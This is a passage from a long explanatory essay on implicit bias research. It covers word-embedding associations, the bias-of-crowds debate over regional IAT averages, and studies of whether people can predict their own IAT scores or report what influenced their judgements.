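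An embedding contains associations, but they produce bias, in the sense of an effect on a judgement, only when someone uses the embedding to make a judgement. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues give the example of a simple program that rates film reviews by adding up how pleasant their words are. A review would get a higher score if the actors had White-sounding names, even if the rest of the text were identical.

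### Did people learn their attitudes from text?

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues proposed that researchers trying to explain prejudice should check whether people are just reproducing regularities they absorbed with their language before looking for malice or institutional causes. They did not expect this to be true in most cases. Others have since called a version of the idea the causal embedding hypothesis, which holds that patterns in which words appear together help create people's associations as well as reflecting them.

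We would see the match between text and IAT scores whether or not people learn their biases from text. People like flowers more than insects, say so when asked, and write accordingly. Their opinions could produce both the text and the IAT scores.

Hauser and Schwarz chose words like "cause" to get around this problem, since people have no opinion about "cause" to express. Their experiments make a shared opinion a less likely explanation. But they accept that they did not control what anyone had read, and that people's existing associations might have led them to use the words as they do. Something in the meaning of "cause" may also suit bad outcomes. The linguist Lelia Glass describes its tendency to appear with words like "damage" as striking and unexplained, given that the verb seems to have a purely logical meaning.

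Hauser and Schwarz cite studies that found the same gender associations in children's books and in speech to children, so it is at least plausible that people encounter them early. They also cite Lewis and Lupyan's comparison of 25 languages, in which the gender associations in a country's language correlated with its average IAT scores. That comparison has the same weakness as the others, because people in a country with traditional views about women will probably express those views in their writing.

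Only an experiment that controls what people read can settle whether language shapes attitudes or reflects them. Snefjella, Lana and Kuperman (2020), in *How emotion is learned*, designed five such experiments to test whether a meaningless word would take on the emotional tone of its surroundings. English speakers read passages containing nine invented words, each of which appeared in only positive, only neutral or only negative contexts, and then took vocabulary tests. Because the words were invented, no earlier opinion could explain a difference between them.

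Even so, learning a new word differs somewhat from acquiring a prejudice. Someone who meets an unknown verb only in descriptions of disasters has good reason to think it means something bad. A first name has no such meaning to work out, and readers already know it is a name. The pairing experiments, which also control exposure, are closer to learning an attitude to a name. In most of them, people who did not notice the pairings learned little or nothing. If people learn attitudes to names from text in the same way, they probably notice at least some of the pairings.

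Counting neighbouring words can also mislead us about what a reader learns. "Lack" mostly appears with good things, such as skills, power and knowledge, yet lacking them is bad. A newspaper that reports discrimination against a group will often print the group's name near unpleasant words, and readers may come away with more sympathy for the group. As with the painkiller and pain, it matters whether people also learn how the two are related.

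### The bias of crowds

In *The Bias of Crowds* (2017), the psychologists Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg argued that IAT scores mostly reflect people's surroundings, of which language is one part. They wanted to explain three puzzling findings. People's scores change a lot within weeks, but the average for a group hardly moves. Young children score about the same as adults, which is odd if biases build up over a lifetime or if early ones do not last. And a person's score only weakly predicts their behaviour, while a region's average score is strongly related to racial inequalities there.

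*Local Legislation is Associated With Regional Transgender Attitudes* gives an example of the first puzzle. People took a race IAT twice, two months apart. Their two scores correlated at only 0.44, compared with 0.88 for their stated preferences, yet the group's average score barely changed.

According to Payne and colleagues, the test picks up whatever associations are easy to bring to mind at that moment, and the surroundings keep prompting some associations more than others. Suppose that students on one campus walk past a Confederate monument on their way to class. Individual scores go up and down because a student may notice the monument one day and not the next, but the campus average stays a little higher than elsewhere because the monument is always there. The theory's name alludes to the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that the average of many independent guesses is often more accurate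 than most of the guesses.

In *Stability and Change in Implicit Bias*, Vuletich and Payne reanalyzed data from 4,842 students on 18 campuses. The original researchers had tried nine ways of reducing racial bias on the IAT. All nine worked at first, but none had a lasting effect. The researchers took this as a sign that people's attitudes are hard to change. Vuletich and Payne found that individual students had not returned to their old scores. The correlation between students' earlier and later scores was 0.25, compared with 0.72 for campus averages.

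### Averages of people or measures of places?

Connor and Evers (2020) replied in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)* that attitudes belonging to individuals would produce the same pattern if the IAT measured them badly. Each score contains a large random error, but averaging hundreds of scores cancels out the errors and reveals even small differences between groups.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect is. Suppose that 270 students on each campus take the test twice. Random error accounts for 75 per cent of the variation in their scores, lasting differences between students on the same campus for 24 per cent, and lasting differences between campuses for just 1 per cent. The correlation between a student's two scores is then 0.25. Averaging divides the first two parts by 270 and leaves the third untouched, so the correlation between a campus's two averages is:

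(0.01 + 0.24/270) / (0.01 + 0.24/270 + 0.75/270) ≈ 0.80

A campus difference too small to help predict any one student's score therefore makes the averages very stable. If we assigned the same students to campuses at random, the 1 per cent would vanish and the correlation would fall back to 0.25. Vuletich and Payne got this result when they reshuffled the real data, which shows that the campuses really differed. But the calculation is the same whether a monument raised the scores on one campus or that campus attracted students who were already more biased.

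In their reply, *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model* (Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg, 2021), the original theorists accept the statistics and say they had already made the same point about averaging. They also clarify that they meant only that differences between places are more reliable than differences between people, not that they are larger, as the 2017 article could be read to say.

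Connor and Evers tried to test the two accounts against each other by imagining that universities expelled students according to their IAT scores. When they removed very high scorers from the most biased campuses and very low scorers from the least biased ones, the campus averages became less stable, so they concluded that the stability had come from individuals. Payne and colleagues reply that the high scorers might be the students who walk past the monument every day. Because this is possible, the test cannot show which account is right.

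In a deliberately absurd comparison, Connor and Evers also report that average race IAT scores on the Project Implicit website are slightly higher on Sundays than on Fridays. The weekday averages are very stable, with a correlation of 0.95, yet a person's previous score explains about 600 times as much of the variation in individual scores as the day of the week does. The researchers argue that if stability showed what a test measures, the IAT would measure weekdays. Payne and colleagues answer that a weekday difference may be meaningless but could matter if discrimination followed the same pattern. The example is still a reason not to infer a cause from stability alone, because different kinds of people may visit the website on Sundays.

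The theorists compare an average IAT score to the fear of people leaving a cinema. If they are more frightened than other people, the film was scary, even though fear is something individuals feel. This reasoning is convincing for films because we assume that the audience was no more fearful than anyone else beforehand, but we cannot assume the same about the biases of people who live in different places.

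### What regional differences can reveal

The best-known regional evidence comes from *Historical roots of implicit bias in slavery* (Payne, Vuletich and Brown-Iannuzzi, 2019), which compared the proportion of each American county's population that was enslaved in 1860 with recent race IAT scores. White residents of counties with more slavery had more pro-White scores on average, with a correlation of 0.37 across counties and 0.64 across states. Black residents of counties with more slavery had less pro-White scores on average. Slavery did not predict White residents' scores on an IAT about body weight, so these places did not simply score higher on every IAT.

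The differences in scores are small. The statistical model predicts a difference of 0.04 on the IAT scale between a county where nobody was enslaved and one where everybody was. That is about the gap between San Francisco (0.33) and the county around Lexington, Kentucky (0.37). In an exploratory analysis, present-day inequality, especially the proportion of poor residents who were Black, accounted for part of the link between slavery and IAT scores. That fits the idea that people pick up associations from the inequality around them, but it would also fit families passing down attitudes.

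In *Legacies of Hate*, Primbs and colleagues (2024) ran a similar study of the Ku Klux Klan. They predicted in advance that counties that once had Klan chapters would have more pro-White IAT scores today, but across many analyses the scores were less pro-White. The bias of crowds theory does not specify which features of a place prompt biased associations, as its authors acknowledge, so its supporters can explain a failure like this afterwards. For the same reason, a success such as the slavery result is weaker evidence for the theory than it would be if the theory had ruled out more possible results.

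Primbs and colleagues cite research in which police used lethal force disproportionately against Black people, and stopped Black drivers disproportionately, in areas with higher average implicit bias scores. The test-takers were residents who had visited a website, not the officers involved, so the results cannot show that an officer's associations affected a decision to shoot. Hehman, Calanchini and colleagues argue more generally that researchers who apply a measure designed for individuals to regions need new evidence of what it measures.

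Tracking places over time gives better evidence of what causes what. *Implicit racial biases are lower in more populous more diverse and less segregated US cities* used IAT scores from 2.7 million people over a decade. Over short periods, changes in a city's social environment came before changes in its scores, as Payne and colleagues' theory predicts. Over longer periods, changes in scores also came before changes in the environment. Biased residents may well shape a city through their choices of where to live and whom to live near.

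People who move offer a more direct test because their surroundings change. In *County-to-county migration is associated with county-level racial bias*, Jin, Calanchini and Ratliff (2025) combined IAT data with census records of 52 million moves. They estimated the average score of each county's newcomers from the average scores of the counties those people had left. For example, if 300 people came from a county averaging 0.40 and 100 from one averaging 0.32, the estimate would be 0.38. Counties whose newcomers came from more biased places later had higher scores, even after the researchers adjusted for each county's earlier score.

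Jin and colleagues suggest that people take their attitudes with them when they move. But if newcomers were changing the average, larger numbers of them should change it more, and the researchers did not find this consistently. Most people move short distances, so the estimate may partly reflect attitudes in the surrounding area, which a county's own score from a single year measures imperfectly. The researchers had no test results from the movers, but they cite a study by Ofosu, Axt and Hehman in which people's biases changed little in the months after a move. This counts somewhat against the view that scores reflect whatever surrounds a person at the time, though a few months may be too short for a new place to have its effect.

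None of the regional studies tested whether people were aware of their biases, and the results give little reason to think that the biases are hidden. IAT scores and stated preferences correlate only weakly among individuals, but in the counties that Jin and colleagues studied, the averages of the two had a correlation of 0.56 to 0.60. Where average IAT scores show a stronger preference for White people, residents also tend to report a stronger one.

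## Do people know which biases they hold?

County averages cannot show whether any one person knows their own biases. A recruiter might share the local preference for White people with or without knowing it. To find out what individuals know, researchers have asked people to predict their own IAT scores before taking the test. People can usually tell which groups they react to more warmly than others. They are much worse at judging how their reactions compare in strength with other people's, and many are surprised when their scores indicate a bias. Psychologists disagree about whether people make accurate predictions by noticing a feeling or by working out what they probably feel.

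Knowing which biases one holds is called content awareness. Someone who correctly predicts that they will react coolly to a group may not know where that reaction came from or whether it affects any of their decisions.

### Predicting five results

A weak match between IAT scores and stated opinions does not show whether people know their reactions, so Hahn, Judd, Hirsh and Blair (2014) asked about opinions and expected test results separately. Gödderz (2023), in *Tell Me Your Biases*, a dissertation by a psychologist who publishes as Goedderz, describes the procedure:

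1. The participant rates how warmly they feel towards each of several groups on a "thermometer" from 0 to 100.
2. The participant looks at the pictures from an upcoming IAT and predicts the result, on a scale that runs from "a lot more positive" towards one group to "a lot more positive" towards the other. They do this for Black people, Latino people, Asian people, celebrities and children, each compared with White adults who are not famous.
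3. The participant takes all five IATs.

Across four studies, the average correlation between a participant's five predictions and five IAT scores was 0.54. The average correlation between the thermometer ratings and the scores was only 0.20, and the ratings added nothing once the researchers accounted for the predictions. The accuracy of the predictions did not depend on whether the researchers described the IAT as revealing true attitudes or culturally learned associations, or on how much they explained about the test.

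Participants could therefore report something about their reactions that they had left out of their thermometer ratings. A person might notice a slightly negative reaction to a group, then think of their belief in equality and their friends in the group, and sincerely give it a warm rating.

### Right order, wrong place

Hahn and colleagues calculated a correlation for each participant and then averaged the correlations. This tests whether people can tell their own reactions apart, regardless of how strongly or mildly they describe them. In the example of an invented recruiter, which illustrates why this matters, positive numbers mean a preference for White adults.

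| Group compared with White adults | IAT score | Prediction (−3 to +3) |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 0.70 | +1.0 |
| Latino people | 0.50 | +0.6 |
| Asian people | 0.30 | +0.2 |
| Celebrities | 0.10 | −0.2 |
| Children | −0.10 | −0.6 |

Each time the score drops by 0.20, the prediction drops by 0.4, so the correlation is a perfect 1. But suppose that scores on the test about Black people and predictions for it both follow a bell curve, with averages of 0.45 and +1.5 and standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.5. The recruiter's score is then higher than about 84 per cent of people's, and the recruiter's prediction is lower than about 84 per cent of people's. The recruiter has ranked all five reactions correctly but still expects to be among the least biased people in the study, despite being among the most biased.

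Real participants showed a milder version of this. When Hahn and colleagues compared people with one another on each test, the average correlation between predictions and scores fell to 0.31. Gödderz calls the missing skill social calibration, meaning the ability to label a reaction as others would. Few people have any way to learn it, because the usual threshold for a "strong" preference, a score above 0.65, is arbitrary, and people rarely compare their racial preferences with other people's. People also like to think well of themselves. On average, participants thought they were less biased than the other participants, which cannot be true of the whole group.

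Poor calibration may not fully explain the drop from 0.54 to 0.31. Comparing people on one test at a time also removes any credit for knowing which groups attract the most bias in general. Part of the drop could therefore mean that people know less about how their own reactions differ from other people's than 0.54 suggests.

### Are they predicting themselves or everyone?

Most people know roughly which groups their society looks down on. If nearly everyone's scores follow a similar pattern, participants could predict their own scores well by guessing what a typical person would show. Hahn and colleagues tested this by comparing each participant's scores with the predictions of another participant picked at random. In one study, they also asked people to predict the results of the average student at their university. Participants' own predictions matched their scores better than the random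 participant's did, and explained part of the scores that their guesses about the average student did not.

*Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, 2024) pooled 17 published and unpublished studies that used the same procedure, counting the original four as one. In all 17, people predicted the pattern of their scores better than chance. The corrected average within-person correlation between predictions and scores was 0.56 overall, 0.61 in laboratory studies and 0.37 in online ones. Online, people's predictions were closer to their thermometer ratings, which were almost unrelated to their scores.

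An earlier version of this analysis, in Gödderz's dissertation, used data from 1,734 people and repeated the random pairing 1,000 times in each study. The uncorrected average was 0.44 for people's own predictions and 0.33, or three-quarters as high, for a stranger's. This suggests that much of the accuracy comes from shared knowledge. When the analysis included both sets of predictions together, people's own still contributed more, at 0.36 compared with 0.21.

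Comparing people's predictions of their own IAT results with one stranger's predictions is a fairly weak test, because the stranger's predictions include that person's own quirks and mistakes. The typical pattern for a whole sample should be a stricter comparison. *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes* reports a laboratory study in which people predicted their results on five IATs about gender stereotypes. Their predictions were more accurate than both random strangers' predictions and the typical pattern.

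Goedderz and Hahn (2024) tested the idea by asking people to predict their IAT scores for pairs of foods. Reactions to food followed a common pattern less closely than reactions to social groups, but people predicted their scores about equally well. *Awareness and Calibration* reports that for baked goods, the average correlation was 0.41 before correction and the median was 0.59. The average is lower because a few people got the order badly wrong. With only five pairs of numbers per person, any one person's correlation can also be high or low by chance.

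Participants in Germany, where the public hears much less about "implicit bias", predicted their scores about as well as those in English-speaking countries. This is weak evidence against the idea that people were repeating what they had heard about the test. But most of the German studies took place in laboratories, where predictions are more accurate, while several of the English-language studies took place online.

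Hahn ran or closely supervised all 17 studies in the meta-analysis, so work by other researchers matters. Gödderz reports that Morris and Kurdi found accurate predictions for a wide range of topics and for a measure that infers attitudes from people's ratings of ambiguous pictures. *Further Evidence for Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (2025) extends the finding across different implicit measures and ways of asking for a prediction. In *Further Evidence That People Are Aware of Their Implicit Attitudes*, possibly part of the same project, Andreychik, Conlon and colleagues (2023) had already reported accurate predictions on two popular measures other than the IAT, so the ability to predict is not limited to that test.

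### Why the results still surprise people

Mahzarin Banaji, who helped define implicit attitudes in 1995, has described taking a race IAT for the first time and thinking, "Something's wrong with this test." Such reactions seem hard to reconcile with people accurately predicting their IAT results. But in a classroom study by Hillard and colleagues, surprise was low, averaging below 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

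Goedderz and Hahn (2022), whose experiments also appear in Goedderz's dissertation, tested three explanations for why people seem surprised by their bias results. People might know they are biased but object to the label, as the invented recruiter would object to the word "strong". They might seldom pay attention to their reactions. Or they might pretend to be surprised because admitting that they expected the result would look bad.

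In the first experiment, 180 people took a race IAT online. Those given their real results averaged 4.27 on a seven-point surprise scale, compared with 2.64 among those told, regardless of their score, that they had no meaningful preference. People told they had a "slight" preference were about as surprised as those told they had a "strong" one. In a second experiment with 302 people, removing words such as "slight" and "strong" from the feedback made no difference, but asking people to predict their result beforehand made them less surprised.

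Predicting a result involves looking at the pictures, paying attention to one's reactions and then marking a scale. The third experiment separated these steps. Some of its 393 participants read that the test measured spontaneous feelings, looked at the pictures and thought about what the test would show. They were less surprised by their results, whether or not they also marked the scale. Marking the scale alone had no detectable effect. If people had been hiding a bias they already knew about, marking the scale alone should have reduced the surprise they reported, because it gave them a chance to admit the bias.

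The instructions to pay attention also described the test fairly gently, which might have made bias easier to accept. In a later experiment, a gentle explanation reduced surprise only when the experimenters also encouraged people to attend to their reactions.

Attention seems to matter, but it explained only about 3.5 per cent of the variation in surprise in the third experiment. The evidence against the labelling explanation is also weaker than Goedderz and Hahn suggest. People were more surprised the further their feedback was from their prediction, with a correlation of 0.65. In an analysis not planned in advance, the researchers estimated how much of attention's effect on surprise came from recognising the direction of the bias and how much from predicting its strength more accurately. The estimates were −0.16 and −0.13 points on the surprise scale. Only the first was statistically significant,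 but they are too similar to show that recognition mattered more.

### Noticing a feeling or working it out

Some theories hold that people can be aware of these reactions all along but do not treat them as their real opinions. These theories explain the gap between predictions and thermometer ratings, but they explain people's surprise less well. They also have trouble explaining the six studies in Hahn and Gawronski's *Facing one's implicit biases*, in which people who predicted their responses to pictures of minority groups became more willing to acknowledge that they were racially biased. According to Gödderz, taking IATs alone had no such effect, although people knew that the tests measured racial attitudes. If they were merely keeping quiet about a known bias, a test that might expose it should also have made them more willing to admit it.

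In *Trait-unconsciousness, State-unconsciousness, Preconsciousness, and Social Miscalibration in the Context of Implicit Evaluations*, Hahn and Goedderz distinguish between reactions that a person can never observe and reactions that the person isn't observing at the moment. They think the IAT doesn't measure the first kind, but sometimes measures the second. People usually don't notice the pressure of their shoes until somebody mentions it, and a recruiter might likewise notice slight unease only when asked about it. On this view, asking people to predict their IAT scores may itself make them aware of a bias. An accurate prediction is therefore evidence that people can notice a bias when asked, but little evidence that they notice it during an ordinary working day.

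Both accounts assume that people sense the reaction they are predicting. But people might instead infer it from their culture, their opinions and their memories of their own behavior. This is hard to rule out with familiar groups, because people know so much about those groups and about themselves.

*Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined* reports eight experiments in which researchers created new attitudes in 6,794 people. They pushed quick reactions and stated opinions in opposite directions, so a participant might speak well of something while reacting to it slightly negatively. Participants' predictions of their quick reactions followed their stated opinions, though the predictions should have followed the reactions if people could sense them. Opinions moved by 0.59 standardised units and predictions by 0.37 in the same direction, while quick reactions moved by 0.22 in the opposite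 direction.

People with higher predictions tended to have higher scores, with an association of 0.30. But this came almost entirely from people whose opinions and reactions agreed, among whom the association was 0.35. It was only 0.06 among people whose opinions and reactions conflicted, such as a recruiter who sincerely believes in equal treatment but reacts coolly to some candidates. *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes* draws the same conclusion from four similar studies with 4,448 people, though some of the data may be the same.

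These experiments are the best evidence for inference, but they created reactions that were new and fairly weak. Gödderz argues that a strong feeling should be easier to notice than a faint one, so people might miss a reaction they acquired minutes ago and still sense one they have had for decades. The studies of familiar groups also show that people do not simply copy their predictions from their stated opinions. In the 17 pooled studies, thermometer ratings did not help explain the pattern of IAT scores beyond what the predictions already explained. People might still have drawn on other knowledge, such as remembering that they had felt tense around certain people.

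Gawronski and Corneille (2024) reviewed the wider research in *Unawareness of attitudes, their environmental causes, and their behavioral effects* and found surprisingly little strong evidence of unawareness, including unawareness of attitudes themselves. For long-held attitudes towards familiar groups, the prediction studies suggest that people can find out a good deal about the pattern of their reactions when asked, but the studies do not show how people do this.

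### Berger's two kinds of awareness

The philosopher Jacob Berger's *Implicit Attitudes and Awareness* offers a way to accept that people can predict their scores while still treating implicit attitudes as different from ordinary ones. It distinguishes two kinds of content awareness. If someone asks where your father lives, your belief simply comes to mind, without your seeming to work out that you hold it. But a patient may accept a psychiatrist's suggestion that they blame their father for everything, because it would explain their behavior. The patient then knows about the belief, but only through what seems to them like evidence. Berger proposes that we can be aware of explicit attitudes in the first way, but of implicit attitudes only in the second way or not at all.

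Berger argues that biased attitudes do not come to mind as directly as other beliefs, partly because people are surprised by their IAT results. If these attitudes did come to mind that directly, the people who were surprised would have to be insincere. Berger acknowledged that there was little direct experimental evidence of surprise. Later experiments by Goedderz and Hahn provide some, but they also found that surprise decreased when people attended to their feelings, which would make sense if people could have noticed those feelings directly all along.

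Berger adds that people usually try to resolve a conflict between two attitudes they know they hold, but people with egalitarian opinions often seem untroubled by their biases until they learn of them. This also fits the view that people can notice a bias but seldom do, since people would not be troubled by a conflict they had not noticed.

Berger answers the prediction studies by comparing participants to a patient who notices yellowing skin and concludes that they have liver disease. The patient may be right, and may have evidence that nobody else has, but cannot sense the state of their liver. Similarly, people could predict their own results better than a stranger could by remembering their past behaviour. The philosopher Jules Holroyd thinks people learn of their implicit attitudes by observing what they do. *A Patchier Picture Still* objects that nobody can observe their performance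 on a test they have not yet taken. Berger's reply also answers this objection, because people can remember similar occasions.

Gut feelings are harder for Berger to explain. The experimenters told participants to consult their feelings, and people can seem to be directly aware of feeling uneasy. Berger replies that the unease may be only a symptom from which people infer the attitude. But if the IAT measures the quick feeling itself, noticing that feeling is already direct content awareness. Berger's reply therefore depends on whether such feelings are part of an implicit attitude, a question Berger leaves open.

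The experiments with newly created attitudes test how people reach a prediction, but Berger's distinction is about how their awareness of an attitude seems to them, so the experiments do not prove Berger right. Someone could base a prediction on their stated opinion without realising it and feel that they had looked inward. Berger suggests asking people how they know about their attitudes, which Hahn and colleagues did not do. A recruiter who says "I've noticed that I cut those interviews short" is inferring the attitude, while one who can only say "I just feel it" seems to be directly aware of it. That answer would show how the awareness seems to the recruiter, who could still be wrong about where it came from.

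## Why do people miss the effect of an irrelevant feature on their own judgement?

The studies in which people predicted their IAT results tested whether they knew about their feelings towards a group, but did not test impact awareness. To know whether the name had raised Heather's score, the recruiter would need some idea of what the score would have been under another name.

People can often report which features they relied on when those features are listed for them and look like good reasons. They are much worse at reporting a feature that seems too trivial or improper to have mattered. This is partly because of how people explain themselves, but much of the difficulty would remain even for an honest and careful judge, because ordinary experience seldom contains the evidence that would expose a small bias.

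### The halo experiment

The "halo effect" is the influence of an overall impression of someone on judgements of their particular qualities. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, tested whether people notice when this happens to them. They showed 118 students at the University of Michigan a seven-minute interview with a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with a fairly strong accent. Half saw him play a warm teacher who enjoyed class discussion, and half saw him play a cold one who allowed little discussion and set weekly quizzes because he didn't trust students to do the reading.

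The students liked the warm teacher much more, rating him an average of 5.48 on an eight-point scale, compared with 3.18 for the cold one. The two groups also differed about things that his attitude to teaching should not have changed. Most who saw the warm teacher found his looks and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold teacher found them irritating. About half found the warm teacher's accent appealing, but the overwhelming majority found the cold teacher's accent irritating.

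The instructor might have smiled more while playing the warm teacher, which would have given students a good reason to prefer his looks. Nisbett and Wilson therefore played the recordings without sound to 34 other students, who rated his looks and mannerisms almost identically in the two versions. Something in the soundtrack must have changed the original ratings of his looks. A silent recording can't show whether he sounded harsher as the cold teacher, so the result for his accent is less certain.

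To test impact awareness, the researchers asked 34 of the original students whether their liking for the teacher had affected their ratings of his looks, mannerisms and accent. Most said it had not. Another 56 students answered the reverse question of whether those qualities had affected how much they liked him. Students who had seen the cold teacher said all three had made them like him less.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that these students had cause and effect backwards, but acknowledged that they might have been partly right. If the accent was irritating in itself, it could have slightly lowered everyone's liking for the teacher. In that case, the students who saw the warm teacher were wrong to think it had made no difference. The samples were also small, and only 34 people, split between two versions, answered the more important question. But the researchers asked about the specific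 influence right after the ratings, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation. The students also had less to hide than someone answering a question about race.

In interviews afterwards, most students stuck to their denials, some heatedly. One insisted, "Before he even began talking, I made my judgment about his appearance." Another had said that liking influenced the ratings, but then explained that he had reversed the question and meant that the accent had made him dislike the teacher.

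### Plausible reasons

In the same year, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made the much broader claim, in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, that people may have little or no direct access to the causes of their judgements. Someone who has to explain a judgement looks for a plausible cause, drawing on ideas from their culture and their own past. They name the real cause correctly if it seems plausible, and otherwise overlook it and name something else. In both cases, they may feel that they have looked inward.

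On this account, people should be especially bad at noticing the effects of the order in which they saw things, of things that didn't happen, and of cues they have few words for, such as tone of voice. In one study that Nisbett and Wilson report, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

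People also reported influences that did not exist. In another study, students read a scene from a novel, with or without a passage describing a baby's messy crib. Of those who read the passage, 86 per cent said it had increased the scene's emotional impact, although leaving it out made no detectable difference.

In the study closest to the recruiter's situation, by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a long application for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details: whether the applicant was described as attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers made four judgements about the applicant, then reported how each detail had affected each judgement. Outsiders who never saw the file predicted how such details would affect them. The table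 shows how closely these answers matched, as correlations across the five details.

| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much the reader liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers correctly reported what had influenced their judgements of intelligence, where everyone knows that an academic record should count, but had almost no idea what had influenced their other judgements. Outsiders who had read nothing gave nearly the same answers. Nisbett and Wilson inferred that both groups were using common knowledge. They proposed that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

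This is a sensible standard, but the study could not apply it to individuals. Each reader saw only one version of the file, so the researchers could measure only average effects, and averaging removes whatever readers knew about their own peculiarities. Each correlation is based on five points and would have to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) adds that subjects and outsiders may give the same answer for different reasons, just as two people can agree that it is raining because one has looked out of the window and the other has read the forecast.

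The same critique argues that the results do not hold up when analysed for demand characteristics, the hints in an experiment about what a participant ought to say. The shoppers, for instance, tended to glance worriedly at the interviewer when asked about position, as if the question made no sense. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that some people might have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. They also admitted choosing situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'.

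Newell and Shanks raised a more basic objection in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, a critical review from 2014. Shoppers probably looked along the row from left to right, comparing each pair with the best so far, and may have switched if the new pair seemed at least as good. If so, position mattered only because it determined which pair came last. The shopper's immediate reason was a comparison of quality, so someone who said "these seemed the best" was reporting that reason correctly.

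The objection refutes the claim that people know nothing about why they chose. But the shopper still did not know that moving the stockings to the left would have changed the choice, and impact awareness requires that knowledge. Similarly, the recruiter who says Heather seemed more experienced may be accurately describing the last step in the judgement without knowing that the name helped produce the impression.

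### Explaining a choice one did not make

Studies that compare groups can show that some people gave mistaken reasons, but not which people. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individuals who did so. They asked 120 people to choose the more attractive of two women's faces in each of 15 trials. In three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

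Participants immediately noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13 per cent. Including those who reported noticing later raised the figure to 26 per cent at most. The faces were often quite different, and even participants who had unlimited time and saw the least similar pairs immediately noticed no more than 27 per cent of swaps. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice choice blindness. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's BPS Digest that later interviews had confirmed that participants had missed the swaps and were not afraid to mention them.

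Some participants justified the choice with a feature that only the substituted face had, which cannot have been the reason for the original choice. Others gave a reason that fitted the face they had originally chosen, for example by praising a woman's smile when the woman in the picture they now held looked solemn. Three raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found no difference between those explanations and the rest in confidence, detail or emotion. How sure someone sounds about a reason is therefore poor evidence that the reason is true.

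The effect also appears outside laboratory studies of photographs. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, secretly switched jams and teas after people had chosen between them, and people detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* summarises later research in which many people still missed such changes after researchers accounted for attention, engagement and social pressure.

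These experiments are weaker evidence about ordinary choices than they might seem. Someone who is holding a picture and has to say why they chose it will look for something attractive in it, and may have forgotten a stranger's face that they saw for a few seconds. Johansson and colleagues drew no conclusion about the mechanism. They also did not test what caused the original choices, so participants may often have known why they preferred a face before the experimenter took it away.

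### Reporting the weights behind a choice

The strongest evidence that people do know their reasons comes from studies in which each person makes enough choices for researchers to measure what influenced them. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people choose between two rental homes, or two films, 100 times. A table listed nine features of each option, such as the size of the home and the traffic nearby. Participants then reported how much each feature had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these reports with their own estimates of the weights that best explained each person's choices.

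In the two studies of homes, the correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86. In the study of films, it averaged 0.57. Many people had used only one feature, which is easy to report, but leaving these people out lowered the averages only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. When Morris and colleagues described the task with homes to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80.

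The researchers also applied the outsider test to individuals. They showed each of several hundred observers all of one participant's choices and paid them according to how accurately they worked out that participant's weights. The observers' average correlations were lower than the participants' own, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Participants therefore knew something that observers did not learn from seeing their choices. This may have been direct knowledge of how they chose, though Morris and colleagues accept that participants could also have drawn on memories of similar decisions or beliefs about themselves.

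*Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, had less encouraging results. The weights inferred from parents' choices had an average correlation of only 0.39 with how important parents said each feature was. About 16 per cent of the choices would have been different if parents had followed the weights they reported. The 0.39 is not directly comparable with the figures for homes and films, because it compares parents with one another on one feature at a time, whereas those figures compare the features within one person. The same difference explains why predictions of IAT scores look better within people than between them.

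Morris's participants saw every feature in a table, had to wait seven seconds before answering, and were told to pay attention to how they were choosing. Recruiters rarely have these advantages. The features were also socially acceptable reasons for choosing a home. Morris and colleagues point out that people may find it harder to report features that they see less explicitly, and that in social choices they may prefer not to know about a bias or not to admit it.

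A high correlation can also hide complete ignorance of one feature. Suppose that a recruiter's scores depend on five features, with these invented weights:

| Feature | Actual weight | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Education | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| References | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Spelling | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Name | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.98, even though the recruiter denies that the name had any influence. Someone can describe their judgement very accurately overall and still miss the part that matters for bias. The studies of homes and films refute the idea that people generally don't know their own reasons, but they did not test features that participants thought should not affect their judgement.

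### Nobody sees the other version

No student in the halo experiment saw both interviews with the teacher. A student who disliked the teacher's face after the cold interview could not find out that it would have looked pleasant after a friendlier one. The researchers could detect the effect because they had two groups to compare. A recruiter reading Latonya's application is in the same position as the student, because the recruiter has no identical application under Heather's name to compare it with.

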